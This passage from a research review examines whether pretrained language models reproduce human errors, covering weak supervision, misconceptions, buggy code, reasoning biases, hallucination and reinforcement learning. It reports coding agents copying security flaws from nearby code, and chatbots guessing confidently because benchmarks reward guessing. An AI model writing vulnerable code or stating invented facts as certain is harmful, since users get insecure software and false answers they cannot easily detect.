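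Their most damaging finding concerns the questions about misconceptions, where a method for telling the truth from popular error would matter most. The rule against contradictions relied on the answer key, forcing answers to the same question to share a label whenever the key gave them the same one. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If a model was sure that London was wrong and labelled it false, the rule made it label the other wrong answers false too. The 90.9 per cent figure is therefore probably too high.

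A deeper reason to doubt that coherence leads to truth is that labels based on what most people believe can be just as predictable from one another as labels based on the facts, and a pretrained model's training text contains a great deal about what people believe. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how pretrained Llama models behave when something other than truth stands out in the data. Because ICM is slow, the paper instead used the faster method of recycled predictions and several methods that use the model's internal activity.

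Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when a character in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random. Another test used politicians' statements whose accuracy was unrelated to which side they favoured. The task was to sort the statements by accuracy, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning. People could easily have supplied the correct labels in both tests, but for questions beyond human ability, nobody would have an answer key to show that a method had used the wrong feature.

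### Strong models with weak supervisors

Another approach keeps the human labels and hopes that the model will do better than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong training in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model standing in for people. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on the result. They measured success by

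performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the accuracy the large model reaches with correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 70 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap.

When a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers added a term to the loss that encouraged it to keep its own confident answers. It recovered far less when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

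Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain such gains by two effects, correction and extension. Suppose a weak supervisor sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets a fifth of them wrong more or less at random. A student that learned in pretraining which reviews resemble each other can correct these errors, because its prediction for a mislabeled review follows the mostly correct labels of similar reviews. Classifiers that learned digits from mostly random labels worked in the same way. Extension applies to reviews the supervisor can't judge. If the supervisor can only judge reviews in English, a student that represents English and French reviews alike can apply what it learned to the French ones. Medvedev and colleagues (2025) proved that some gain is possible even without pretraining. A simple two-layer network can outperform a smaller one that supplied all its labels, provided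 training stops early enough. They also proved limits on how large the gain can be.

Neither effect helps if the supervisor misreads every sarcastic review. Similar reviews then all get the wrong label, and the student can learn the rule that sarcastic reviews are positive. Burns and colleagues found that students began to copy their supervisors' mistakes during training. Accuracy often peaked early and then fell as the student fitted the labels more closely. They also warned that people's mistakes might be easier to copy than a small model's, because a pretrained model has read so many of them. Their experiments used small models as supervisors, so they couldn't test this.

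When Wen and colleagues prompted the pretrained model with their freelancers' guesses about the bloggers, which were right only 54 per cent of the time, it did much worse than it could with correct labels. They also fine-tuned Llama on GPT-4o's answers to the questions about misconceptions. GPT-4o is a fairly strong supervisor, and they took a vote over ten of its answers to each question, which should have removed most occasional errors. Llama still reached only 81.9 per cent, compared with 92.0 with gold labels, probably because the vote left GPT-4o's consistent mistakes in place and Llama learned them.

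One way to avoid bad labels is to train only on questions easy enough for people to answer correctly. Canavan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity as it read statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. Given one of each, the classifier ranked them correctly 87 per cent of the time with the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 67 per cent with the 8-billion one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But this method, too, sorted the politicians' statements by political leaning rather than accuracy.

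### Disagreement that is not error

So far, a label that differs from the majority's has counted as either a mistake or a rare correct answer, but on matters of taste or values it may be neither. Suppose 35 per cent of people find a joke offensive. A majority vote of three randomly chosen annotators will call the joke offensive 28 per cent of the time, and a vote of 101 annotators will do so about once in a thousand times. In Condorcet's theorem, adding jurors makes the verdict more likely to be correct, but here adding annotators only makes the label more likely to leave out the view of the 35 per cent who find the joke offensive.

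If 35 per cent of a population call a joke offensive, a pretrained model that matched that population would call it offensive 35 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and never at a temperature near 0. Lowering the temperature to remove slips therefore also removes the minority's judgement.

The tests for replacing annotators have the same effect. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of annotators who disagree on principle. A model that agrees with the large group usually passed, while one that agrees with the small group rarely did if the large group dominated the pool. They suggest running the test separately within each group, or failing any model that raises the panel's agreement well above the level among people. Both remedies depend on the researcher already suspecting that the disagreement is real. Asking the same people twice can help show whether it is. The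 eye doctors in Guan and colleagues' study agreed with themselves more often than with each other, so some of their differences weren't slips. But a doctor who always grades too harshly would also be consistent, so a stable difference may still be a mistake.

Pretrained models seem to keep some of this variety. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, cite earlier findings that pretrained models reflect the values of different countries better than models with later training do. They used ICM to have a pretrained Llama model fill in how a given group would answer survey questions. They then gave those answers as examples to a chat model, which predicted the group's other answers. On a survey of people in different countries, the chat model was right 71.7 per cent of the time with these examples and 71.2 per cent with examples from the real survey.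 On a survey of American Democrats, Republicans and Independents, the figures were 81.9 and 81.0 per cent. Examples that were equally accurate but less coherent did about eight points worse on both surveys.

The averages include some failures. The ICM examples helped a good deal with Turkey and Jordan, made no clear difference for Nigeria and Russia, and made predictions for Brazil worse. They helped with Democrats and Republicans but not with Independents, perhaps because the method looks for answers that predict one another and so works better for people whose opinions on different issues are closely linked. The "correct" answer for each country was the one most respondents there had chosen, so the problem of the majority vote remains at the country level. A model could score 100 per cent while ignoring every minority within every country.

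For moral questions, it may not be possible to write an answer key. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei use ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* partly because people hold different moral frameworks and any set of gold labels has to favour some of them. Labelling without annotators still favours some frameworks, because ICM's search settles on a single label for each case. A method that could detect such questions would at least assign lower confidence to its answers. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with normative political claims, hoping for confident scores on the maths and middling ones on the politics. Every method without gold labels was about as confident on the politics as on the maths.

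## Evidence that pretrained models reproduce human errors

A model trained on labels from annotators or a weaker model can learn the consistent mistakes in those labels. Pretraining text also contains many consistent mistakes, and since 2021 researchers have built tests to see which ones appear in a model's output. A wrong answer on such a test can have several causes, and a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

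### Shared misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief or a superstition. One is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call an answer like the second an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that is likely in the training text. They contrast it with GPT-3's claim that 1241 × 123 is 14,812 (it is 152,643), an error that comes from learning the training text too poorly. As models get better at predicting text, they should make fewer arithmetic mistakes and produce more imitative falsehoods.

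GPT-3 did become less truthful as it grew:

| Parameters | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 79.4% |

But the share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall overall. Lin and colleagues counted "I have no comment" and empty remarks about mirrors as true, and the small models scored well mainly by giving answers like these. The larger models gave popular falsehoods instead of the empty remarks.

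The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions also exaggerates the trend. They dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then added 380 without testing them on the model. On those 380, the average truth score fell from 0.38 to 0.26 as the GPT-3 models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, then rose to 0.28 for the largest. Still, a second family of models, which was not used to choose the questions, showed a similar decline. And when Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The largest GPT-3 wrongly gave China as the origin of fortune cookies but correctly gave the United States as the origin of chocolate chip cookies.

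Lowering the temperature doesn't prevent these errors, since the results already come from a temperature of 0. A low temperature can even make errors more frequent when the misconception is the most common answer, as the earlier worked example of shared error showed. Lin and colleagues also tried a prompt that presented the answers as those of a professor who avoids common myths and declines to comment unless certain. True answers from the largest GPT-3 rose from 20 to 58 per cent, but answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18 to 21 per cent. Most of the gain in true answers came from the model declining to answer. A person with internet access gave true and informative answers 87 per cent of the time.

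Newer models soon did better, and one early comparison isolates the effect of later training. Anthropic trained models to behave as though they always had a prompt asking for helpful and honest answers. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the largest of these models improved with size, while Anthropic's models without this training got worse with size, as GPT-3 had. Later training can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's Gopher also improved at the largest sizes. Gopher differed in its pretraining text, which its developers had filtered more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. More text of the same kind would only teach a model more exactly how common each misconception is, but a better selection of text can change which answer is most common.

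Pretrained models can also recognize many of these falsehoods, as Wen and colleagues' Llama model did when it learned from correctly labelled answers to the TruthfulQA questions. Later training may therefore largely change which answer a model gives, without teaching it new facts. It's hard to say how much of the effect of later training this explains, partly because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and newer models' training data may include them.

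### Errors that the context calls for

If a file already contains three bugs, the next function in it is more likely than usual to contain one. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested whether Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code, had learned this pattern. They placed three solved problems before each new one. The solutions were either all correct or all contained a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing the model to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs helped only a little.

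A model that writes worse code after buggy examples is predicting correctly. Suppose half of all files come from careful programmers, who get 5 per cent of their functions wrong, and half from careless ones, who get 40 per cent wrong. After three correct functions, the chance of a bug in the next one is 12 per cent. After three buggy ones, it is 40 per cent. A model that wrote equally good code in both files would have a higher loss. This behaviour is a fault only for the user, who wants the best code the model can write. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that bigger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy examples. But the gap between how well they did after buggy examples and after clean ones was larger.

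In this example, a temperature near 0 would solve the problem, because even careless programmers get most functions right. But Chen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2 and the gap remained, probably because the buggy continuation had become the most likely one on some problems.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put a bug inside the function that the model had to finish. On one set of problems, success rates fell from 41–55 per cent to 0.5–3 per cent. The models often wrote the same ending as they would have without the bug, which looks more like failing to react to a small change than like imitating a bad programmer. They did somewhat better if they discarded the unfinished code and started again.

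Current systems still show the effect. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five coding agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The two tasks in each of 20 pairs differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. On average, the agents wrote secure code 35 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of secure code fell from 91 to 42 per cent.

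In a second set of tasks, three of the agents wrote a web application next to finished applications that they didn't need. When the finished applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was 3.4 points lower than when there were none nearby. But finished applications with flaws that couldn't occur in the new one made no consistent difference. The agents therefore seem to have copied specific patterns. If they had inferred that they were working among careless programmers, any flaw should have made their code worse.

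Better prompts narrowed the gap but did not close it. With a reminder to follow good security practice, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time when the similar code was secure, but only 68 per cent of the time when it wasn't. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the flawed code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw about 70 per cent of the time. However, the agents had received extensive further training after pretraining, and training an agent to respect a project's conventions could also lead it to reproduce flaws in similar code. The effect does not appear in every test. In an experiment with 200 functions, *SoK* (2025) found that models reproduced vulnerabilities at least as often after seeing the patched version of a function as after seeing the vulnerable one.

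### Bugs with a history

A model may also write a known bug when the preceding code is correct. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, collected 546 bugs that developers had made and later fixed in Java projects. They gave seven models the code up to the faulty line and compared each model's next line with the bug and the fix. On average, 149 of a model's completions were closer to the bug, 151 were closer to the fix, and the rest resembled neither. About 40 per cent of the models' buggy lines matched the original bug exactly, and for GPT-4o the figure was 83 per cent. (The overall figure in the paper's summary is 44 per cent, but its counts for the seven models give 40.)

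A model that reproduces a programmer's bug exactly may have memorised it, or it may have made the same natural mistake independently. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Model See, Model Do?* using code models trained largely on a public collection, which they could check for each bug and its fix. In 67 per cent of their examples, the collection contained neither, yet the models still wrote the buggy line far more often than the fix. The models were considerably more likely to write a bug if it had appeared in training, while the presence of the fix helped only slightly. This suggests that memorisation explains part of the effect, and that removing old buggy versions from the training text might help more than adding corrected ones.

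Guo and colleagues also tried voting, in which they generated several completions and chose the one most similar to the others. This made the output more consistent but didn't significantly reduce errors, as one would expect if a model's most likely completion is often the bug. All seven models did better on 546 similar lines with no recorded bug. GPT-4, for example, wrote exactly the right line 30 per cent of the time there, compared with 12 per cent on the historically buggy lines. Results for the buggy lines are therefore a poor guide to how models do on ordinary code.

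### Biases of judgement

People accept an invalid argument far more readily when its conclusion sounds true, which psychologists call a content effect. For example, they are more likely to accept "All students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays" than "All students read, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors." Neither argument is valid, since the readers who write essays or are professors might not include any students.

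Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and five language models newly written arguments of this kind. The people and all five models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. The models included Chinchilla and two sizes of PaLM 2, which had only been pretrained, so pretraining is enough to produce the effect.

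They also used the Wason task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, but many people choose 3 instead of 7. People find the same puzzle much easier when the rule concerns the legal drinking age and the cards show drinks and ages. The models were generally more accurate than people on this task, but the content affected them more. The effect was clear in two of the pretrained models and in GPT-3.5, which had further training after pretraining. It was borderline in the third pretrained model and in an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2. These results give no consistent sign that further training causes or removes the effect.

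A content effect can arise without a model copying human mistakes. Most text describes the real world, so a model learns to give believable sentences a high probability. If a prompt begins "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", the logical continuation is that seas are smaller than puddles, but the believable one is that seas are bigger. A model could favour the believable continuation even if everyone who wrote its training text reasoned perfectly. More data would teach it the facts better without weakening this tendency, and a low temperature would only make the most probable answer even more likely. Rewording the problem with made-up words is more promising because it removes the believable answer, although models and people both called such arguments valid slightly too often.

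Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found stronger omission bias in chatbots than in people. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful failure to act less harshly than an equally harmful action (*CogBias*, 2026). Most of the chatbots also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question was reworded. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that these biases probably came from training the models as chatbots. If so, the biases aren't evidence that pretraining amplifies human error.

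A low temperature can also make a model look more biased than people, because it turns a majority's preference for inaction into a unanimous one. Raising the temperature to 1 would remove that amplification but not the bias. Models can differ from people in other ways. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that models' choices in dilemmas about driverless cars differed from people's, sometimes very strongly, and changed with the language of the prompt.

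Omission bias may not be an error. Some philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a model whose answers favor inaction may be reproducing a disputed moral view rather than a mistake.

### Errors that no demonstrator made

Models also make mistakes that they can't have copied from people. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one study that found common human mistakes in Codex's code, and another that found ten bug patterns in model-written code that differ from the bugs people write.

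Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a pretrained model will state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their argument builds on a result by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It is easiest to follow with birthdays:

1. Birthdays follow no pattern. Someone who has never read a person's birthday can only guess among 365 dates.
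2. Suppose 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text are the only one about that person. Then about 20 per cent of new statements from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. To see why, remove one statement at random. One time in five, it was the only one about that person, who is now as unknown to the text as the subject of a new statement might be.
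3. Next-token training pushes a model towards calibration, so it has to leave about 20 per cent of its probability for birthdays it has never seen.
4. For each of those people, one date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model can't tell which is which. Nearly all of that 20 per cent therefore goes to false statements.

Kalai and colleagues extend this to models that answer questions and to text that sometimes says "I don't know". With at least 99 per cent probability, the error rate is no lower than

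s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of statements about facts that appear once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training statements and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 0.2, m = 364 and perfect calibration, a billion statements give a minimum error rate of 19 per cent. A million statements give only 8 per cent, so the simple rule that the error rate is at least s needs a very large N.

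In this argument, a model does worse than its sources. For example, it makes up a date of birth that the obituary's writer knew. The predictor with the lowest possible loss wouldn't do this, because it would match a text that contains no errors. But Kalai and colleagues note that training such a predictor would take a prohibitive amount of data.

Despite the word "must" in Kalai and Vempala's title, their result applies to calibrated models and isn't a limit on AI systems in general. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model doesn't have to guess. A program with a database and a calculator that said "I don't know" to everything else would never state a falsehood, though it would predict text very badly. The argument gives a good reason to expect invented facts about obscure people, but the 20 per cent shouldn't be read as a forecast for any real model. Other facts tend to have some pattern,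 unlike birthdays, and Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the sizes of the effects varied a great deal with the model and the data. They treat the relationship between rare facts, calibration and false statements as qualitative.

A low temperature doesn't help with an unknown birthday, because the most probable date is no more likely to be right than the others. More data helps if it repeats the rare facts, but it usually adds new rare facts too. If a text grows tenfold and a fifth of its statements still concern people mentioned once, the minimum error rate hardly changes. Prompting the model to say "I don't know" when unsure can work in principle, but when Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek chatbot to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They attribute part of this to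 later training, since most chatbot tests give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing.

Because the three dates differ, we can tell that the model was guessing. Asking the same question several times at a temperature of 1 will usually expose an invented birthday in this way. It is much less likely to expose a misconception that most writers share, because the model will give the same wrong answer nearly every time.

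## What sampling and reinforcement learning add to a pretrained model

Pretrained models repeat the misconceptions and bugs in their training text, but in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that nobody who wrote that text had solved.

### Two results from 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

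In July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was that if a map uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, and is reversible near every point, then it is reversible as a whole. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out a map that meets the condition but sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed. This is very quick to check, but finding such a map by brute force looks hopeless, because by Tao's count 1,299 equations have to hold at once and a typical polynomial of the map's degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with a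 proof checker.

These results show that AI can go beyond what people have written, but they leave open whether next-token training alone is enough, because OpenAI and Anthropic train their models further, partly by reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear how much invention the unit distance proof involved. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the proof's tools were not new, although their use on this problem apparently was. That sounds like Cunningham's interpolation, in which a model combines what different people knew. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, also credits persistence, since an AI can try all the known methods and keep going longer than a person without getting overwhelmed. Persistence depends partly on how much computing someone is willing to pay for, and a pretrained model can also make many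 attempts.

### One try and many tries

Developers often improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common version called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times and earns a reward r of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt then gets a score,

A = (r − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation),

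and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one attempt in eight is right, it scores +2.65 and the other seven score −0.38 each. If all eight fail, there is no difference between them and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method needs no human solutions, but it can only reinforce something the model already does at least occasionally.

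*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning can solve any problems that the pretrained model couldn't. It used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

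Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 80 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single try (pass@1) has risen from 2 to 40 per cent. But its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) has fallen from 99 to 50 per cent, because the pretrained model would nearly always solve both problems within 256 tries and the trained model can solve only the first.

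Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. The table shows the results for the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B before and after 450 steps of GRPO.

| Problems | One try, before | One try, after | 256 tries, before | 256 tries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| New, from the same collection | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500, a standard test | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

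Given many tries, a pretrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve, and often narrows that range.

The evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve is less consistent than the evidence that it fails to extend that range. After only 150 steps, GRPO was a point ahead of the pretrained model on MATH500 at 256 tries, and three other reinforcement learning methods were level or slightly ahead on the new problems. The losses were clearer after longer training.

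Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a small model learns to predict the written-out solutions of a stronger one. This raised pass@k at every k they tried. Distillation is next-token training on another model's output, so in these experiments imitation, unlike reinforcement learning, extended the range of problems the model could solve.

The main rebuttal is that pass@k also counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting the right one at least once. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than its pretrained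 version at every k up to 1,024.

But guessing can't fully explain the crossover. Yue and colleagues also saw it in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass all the tests by luck. They also read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The pretrained model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt was sound. Wen, Liu and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning. They checked it by hand, but it had learned from a model trained by reinforcement learning and might rate reasoning laid out in that style more highly.

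They also prove that GRPO encourages sound reasoning even though it rewards only answers. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed reasoning 20 per cent of the time, attempts with sound reasoning will on average score higher than the others in their group. This explains how reasoning could improve without anyone grading it, but GRPO can only amplify sound reasoning that the model already produces in some of its attempts at a problem.

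### Sampling whole answers

If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely solutions more likely, a better way of sampling might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw whole answers with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the pretrained model's probability for the complete text and α is greater than 1. Low-temperature sampling instead raises each token's probability to a power, and the two methods can favour opposite answers.

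Suppose a model writes a solution in two steps. It has a 40 per cent chance of starting by factorizing, which always leads to the same second step and the right answer. It has a 60 per cent chance of starting by guessing, after which it is equally likely to write any of three wrong answers. Each complete wrong solution therefore has a probability of 20 per cent, half that of the right one.

| Power α (temperature 1/α) | Right answer, power applied to each token | Right answer, power applied to the whole solution |
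|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 57% |
| 4 | 16% | 84% |
| Very large | 0% | 100% |

Low-temperature sampling picks the first step without accounting for where it leads, so it favours guessing more as the temperature falls. Raising the probability of each whole solution to the power α = 2 instead gives the one factorizing solution a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the three guessing solutions a combined weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so factorizing becomes more likely than guessing.

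Nobody can list every possible solution to a real problem, so Karan and Du approximate the target distribution. Their program has the model write a draft, then rewrite everything after a randomly chosen point. It accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours whichever version has the higher probability, then repeats. With α = 4, this used nearly nine times as many tokens as writing one answer. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler with the same target distribution that runs 7 to 40 times faster at similar accuracy.

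The table gives Karan and Du's results for two pretrained models. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Whole-answer sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
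| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

On mathematics with the first model, whole-answer sampling recovered about 87 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning, but an ordinary low temperature alone recovered two thirds of the gain. In Karan and Du's most striking comparison, whole-answer sampling beat reinforcement learning by almost 60 points on programming with a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. This is weak evidence about pretraining, because the model had already been instruction-tuned and reinforcement learning on mathematics had lowered its programming score from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent.

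Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, got a different result when they tried the same sampler on harder problems, from the AIME. On the 2025 problems, Qwen3-4B scored 13.8 per cent with the sampler, about the same as the 13.3 per cent it scored by always taking the most probable token. With reinforcement learning, it scored 22.9 per cent. On the 2024 problems, the sampler did worse than always taking the most probable token.

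They then let the pretrained model write, but used the reinforcement-trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain on 120 AIME problems, so a few decisions mattered far more than the rest, as in the chess games. Forcing the pretrained model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 per cent of the gain. Using the pretrained model's own top token at the points of disagreement, instead of the trained model's, lost most of the remaining benefit. The gain therefore came from the particular tokens chosen and not just from taking the most likely one.

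Part of the difference is probably in how answers are laid out. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) traces the changes inside several models mostly to features that control layout, and recovers about 80 per cent of the gain by adjusting those features. A pretrained model's score on its first try may therefore understate what it can do. But the AIME results suggest that on hard problems the model's probabilities often don't identify the right next step.

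### Voting over a model's own answers

Voting is a simpler way to use many attempts. A program draws, say, 16 solutions and keeps the most common final answer. Unlike sampling whole solutions by their probability, voting adds together the probabilities of all solutions that reach the same answer. If a model reaches the right answer through six different solutions, each with a probability of 10 per cent, and a wrong answer through a single stock solution with a probability of 40 per cent, the right answer should win a large vote by 60 to 40. Whole-solution sampling with α = 2 would give the right answer only 27 per cent of the time.

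Voting among a model's responses can't produce an answer that none of them contains. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition problems to three openly available models and drew 16 responses to each problem from each model. The majority vote was right 78.4 per cent of the time, and at least one of the 16 responses was correct 87.7 per cent of the time. When the majority was wrong, a correct answer was present in only 43 per cent of cases, so even a perfect judge of the responses would have failed in the other 57 per cent.

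Ma and Zhang found that sampling more of the same reasoning hardly improved a model's answers. They drew eight more responses and changed the original answer only if at least six agreed on a different one, which rarely happened. When they instead ran eight programs written by the model and applied the same rule to the outputs, they corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong. A program's output depends on a calculation, so it can contradict a plausible answer from the model.

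All three models had already been trained in reasoning, so these figures don't measure what a pretrained model can do. They show that a vote can still miss solutions even after such training.

### Whether reinforcement learning builds new abilities

Pass@k compares the model at the start of training with the model at the end. But the model keeps changing during reinforcement learning, and learning to solve easy problems can help it solve harder ones. Suppose a pretrained model gets each step of a solution right 30 per cent of the time. It solves two-step problems 9 per cent of the time, which is often enough to learn from. It solves ten-step problems only once in about 170,000 tries, so 1,024 tries at one would almost certainly all fail, even though the model can already get each step right some of the time. If practice on the short problems raises its accuracy per step to 90 per cent, it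 will solve ten-step problems 35 per cent of the time.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed something close to this in a model pretrained only on text they had generated. The text consisted of strings of letters and rules for rewriting them, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". After pretraining, the model had to reduce long strings to a single letter, and it was rewarded only if that letter was right.

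The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256 tokens allowed. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 tries each, whereas the model trained by reinforcement learning solved some of them within 16 tries. That model first became more reliable at the basic rules and then began to merge them, for instance by turning "bae" straight into "a" without the intermediate "bc".

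A copy of the model was also trained to imitate its own successes, through next-token training on the attempts that had reached the right letter. This copy improved faster at first than the model trained with reinforcement learning, but soon levelled off. A successful attempt can contain invalid steps that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies those too. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of steps that are common in failed attempts, so it gradually removed the invalid steps.

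This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can build something new, although the problems were difficult because the length of the model's output was limited. With more room to write, the pretrained model might have solved some of them with a longer solution. Training added a shorter procedure. The procedures generalized, at least in a second experiment that used Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. In seven of nine circuits, the model correctly applied a type of shortcut that nobody had shown it and that training had never required.

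Other researchers have tested whether models can learn to combine skills they have only used separately, and their results conflict. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that reinforcement learning can teach models that know two functions to apply one to the result of the other. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no improvement unless earlier training had included some combined examples. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on separate skills, but these seldom carried over to problems that required combining them.

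*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit (going back to 0 after 9). All three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that mixed the two, even in 64 tries. Qu then applied the same reinforcement learning to each model, and to copies that had first seen 100 worked examples of mixed problems. The figures are success rates on a single try.

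| Model | Separate skills only | After reinforcement learning | With 100 mixed examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
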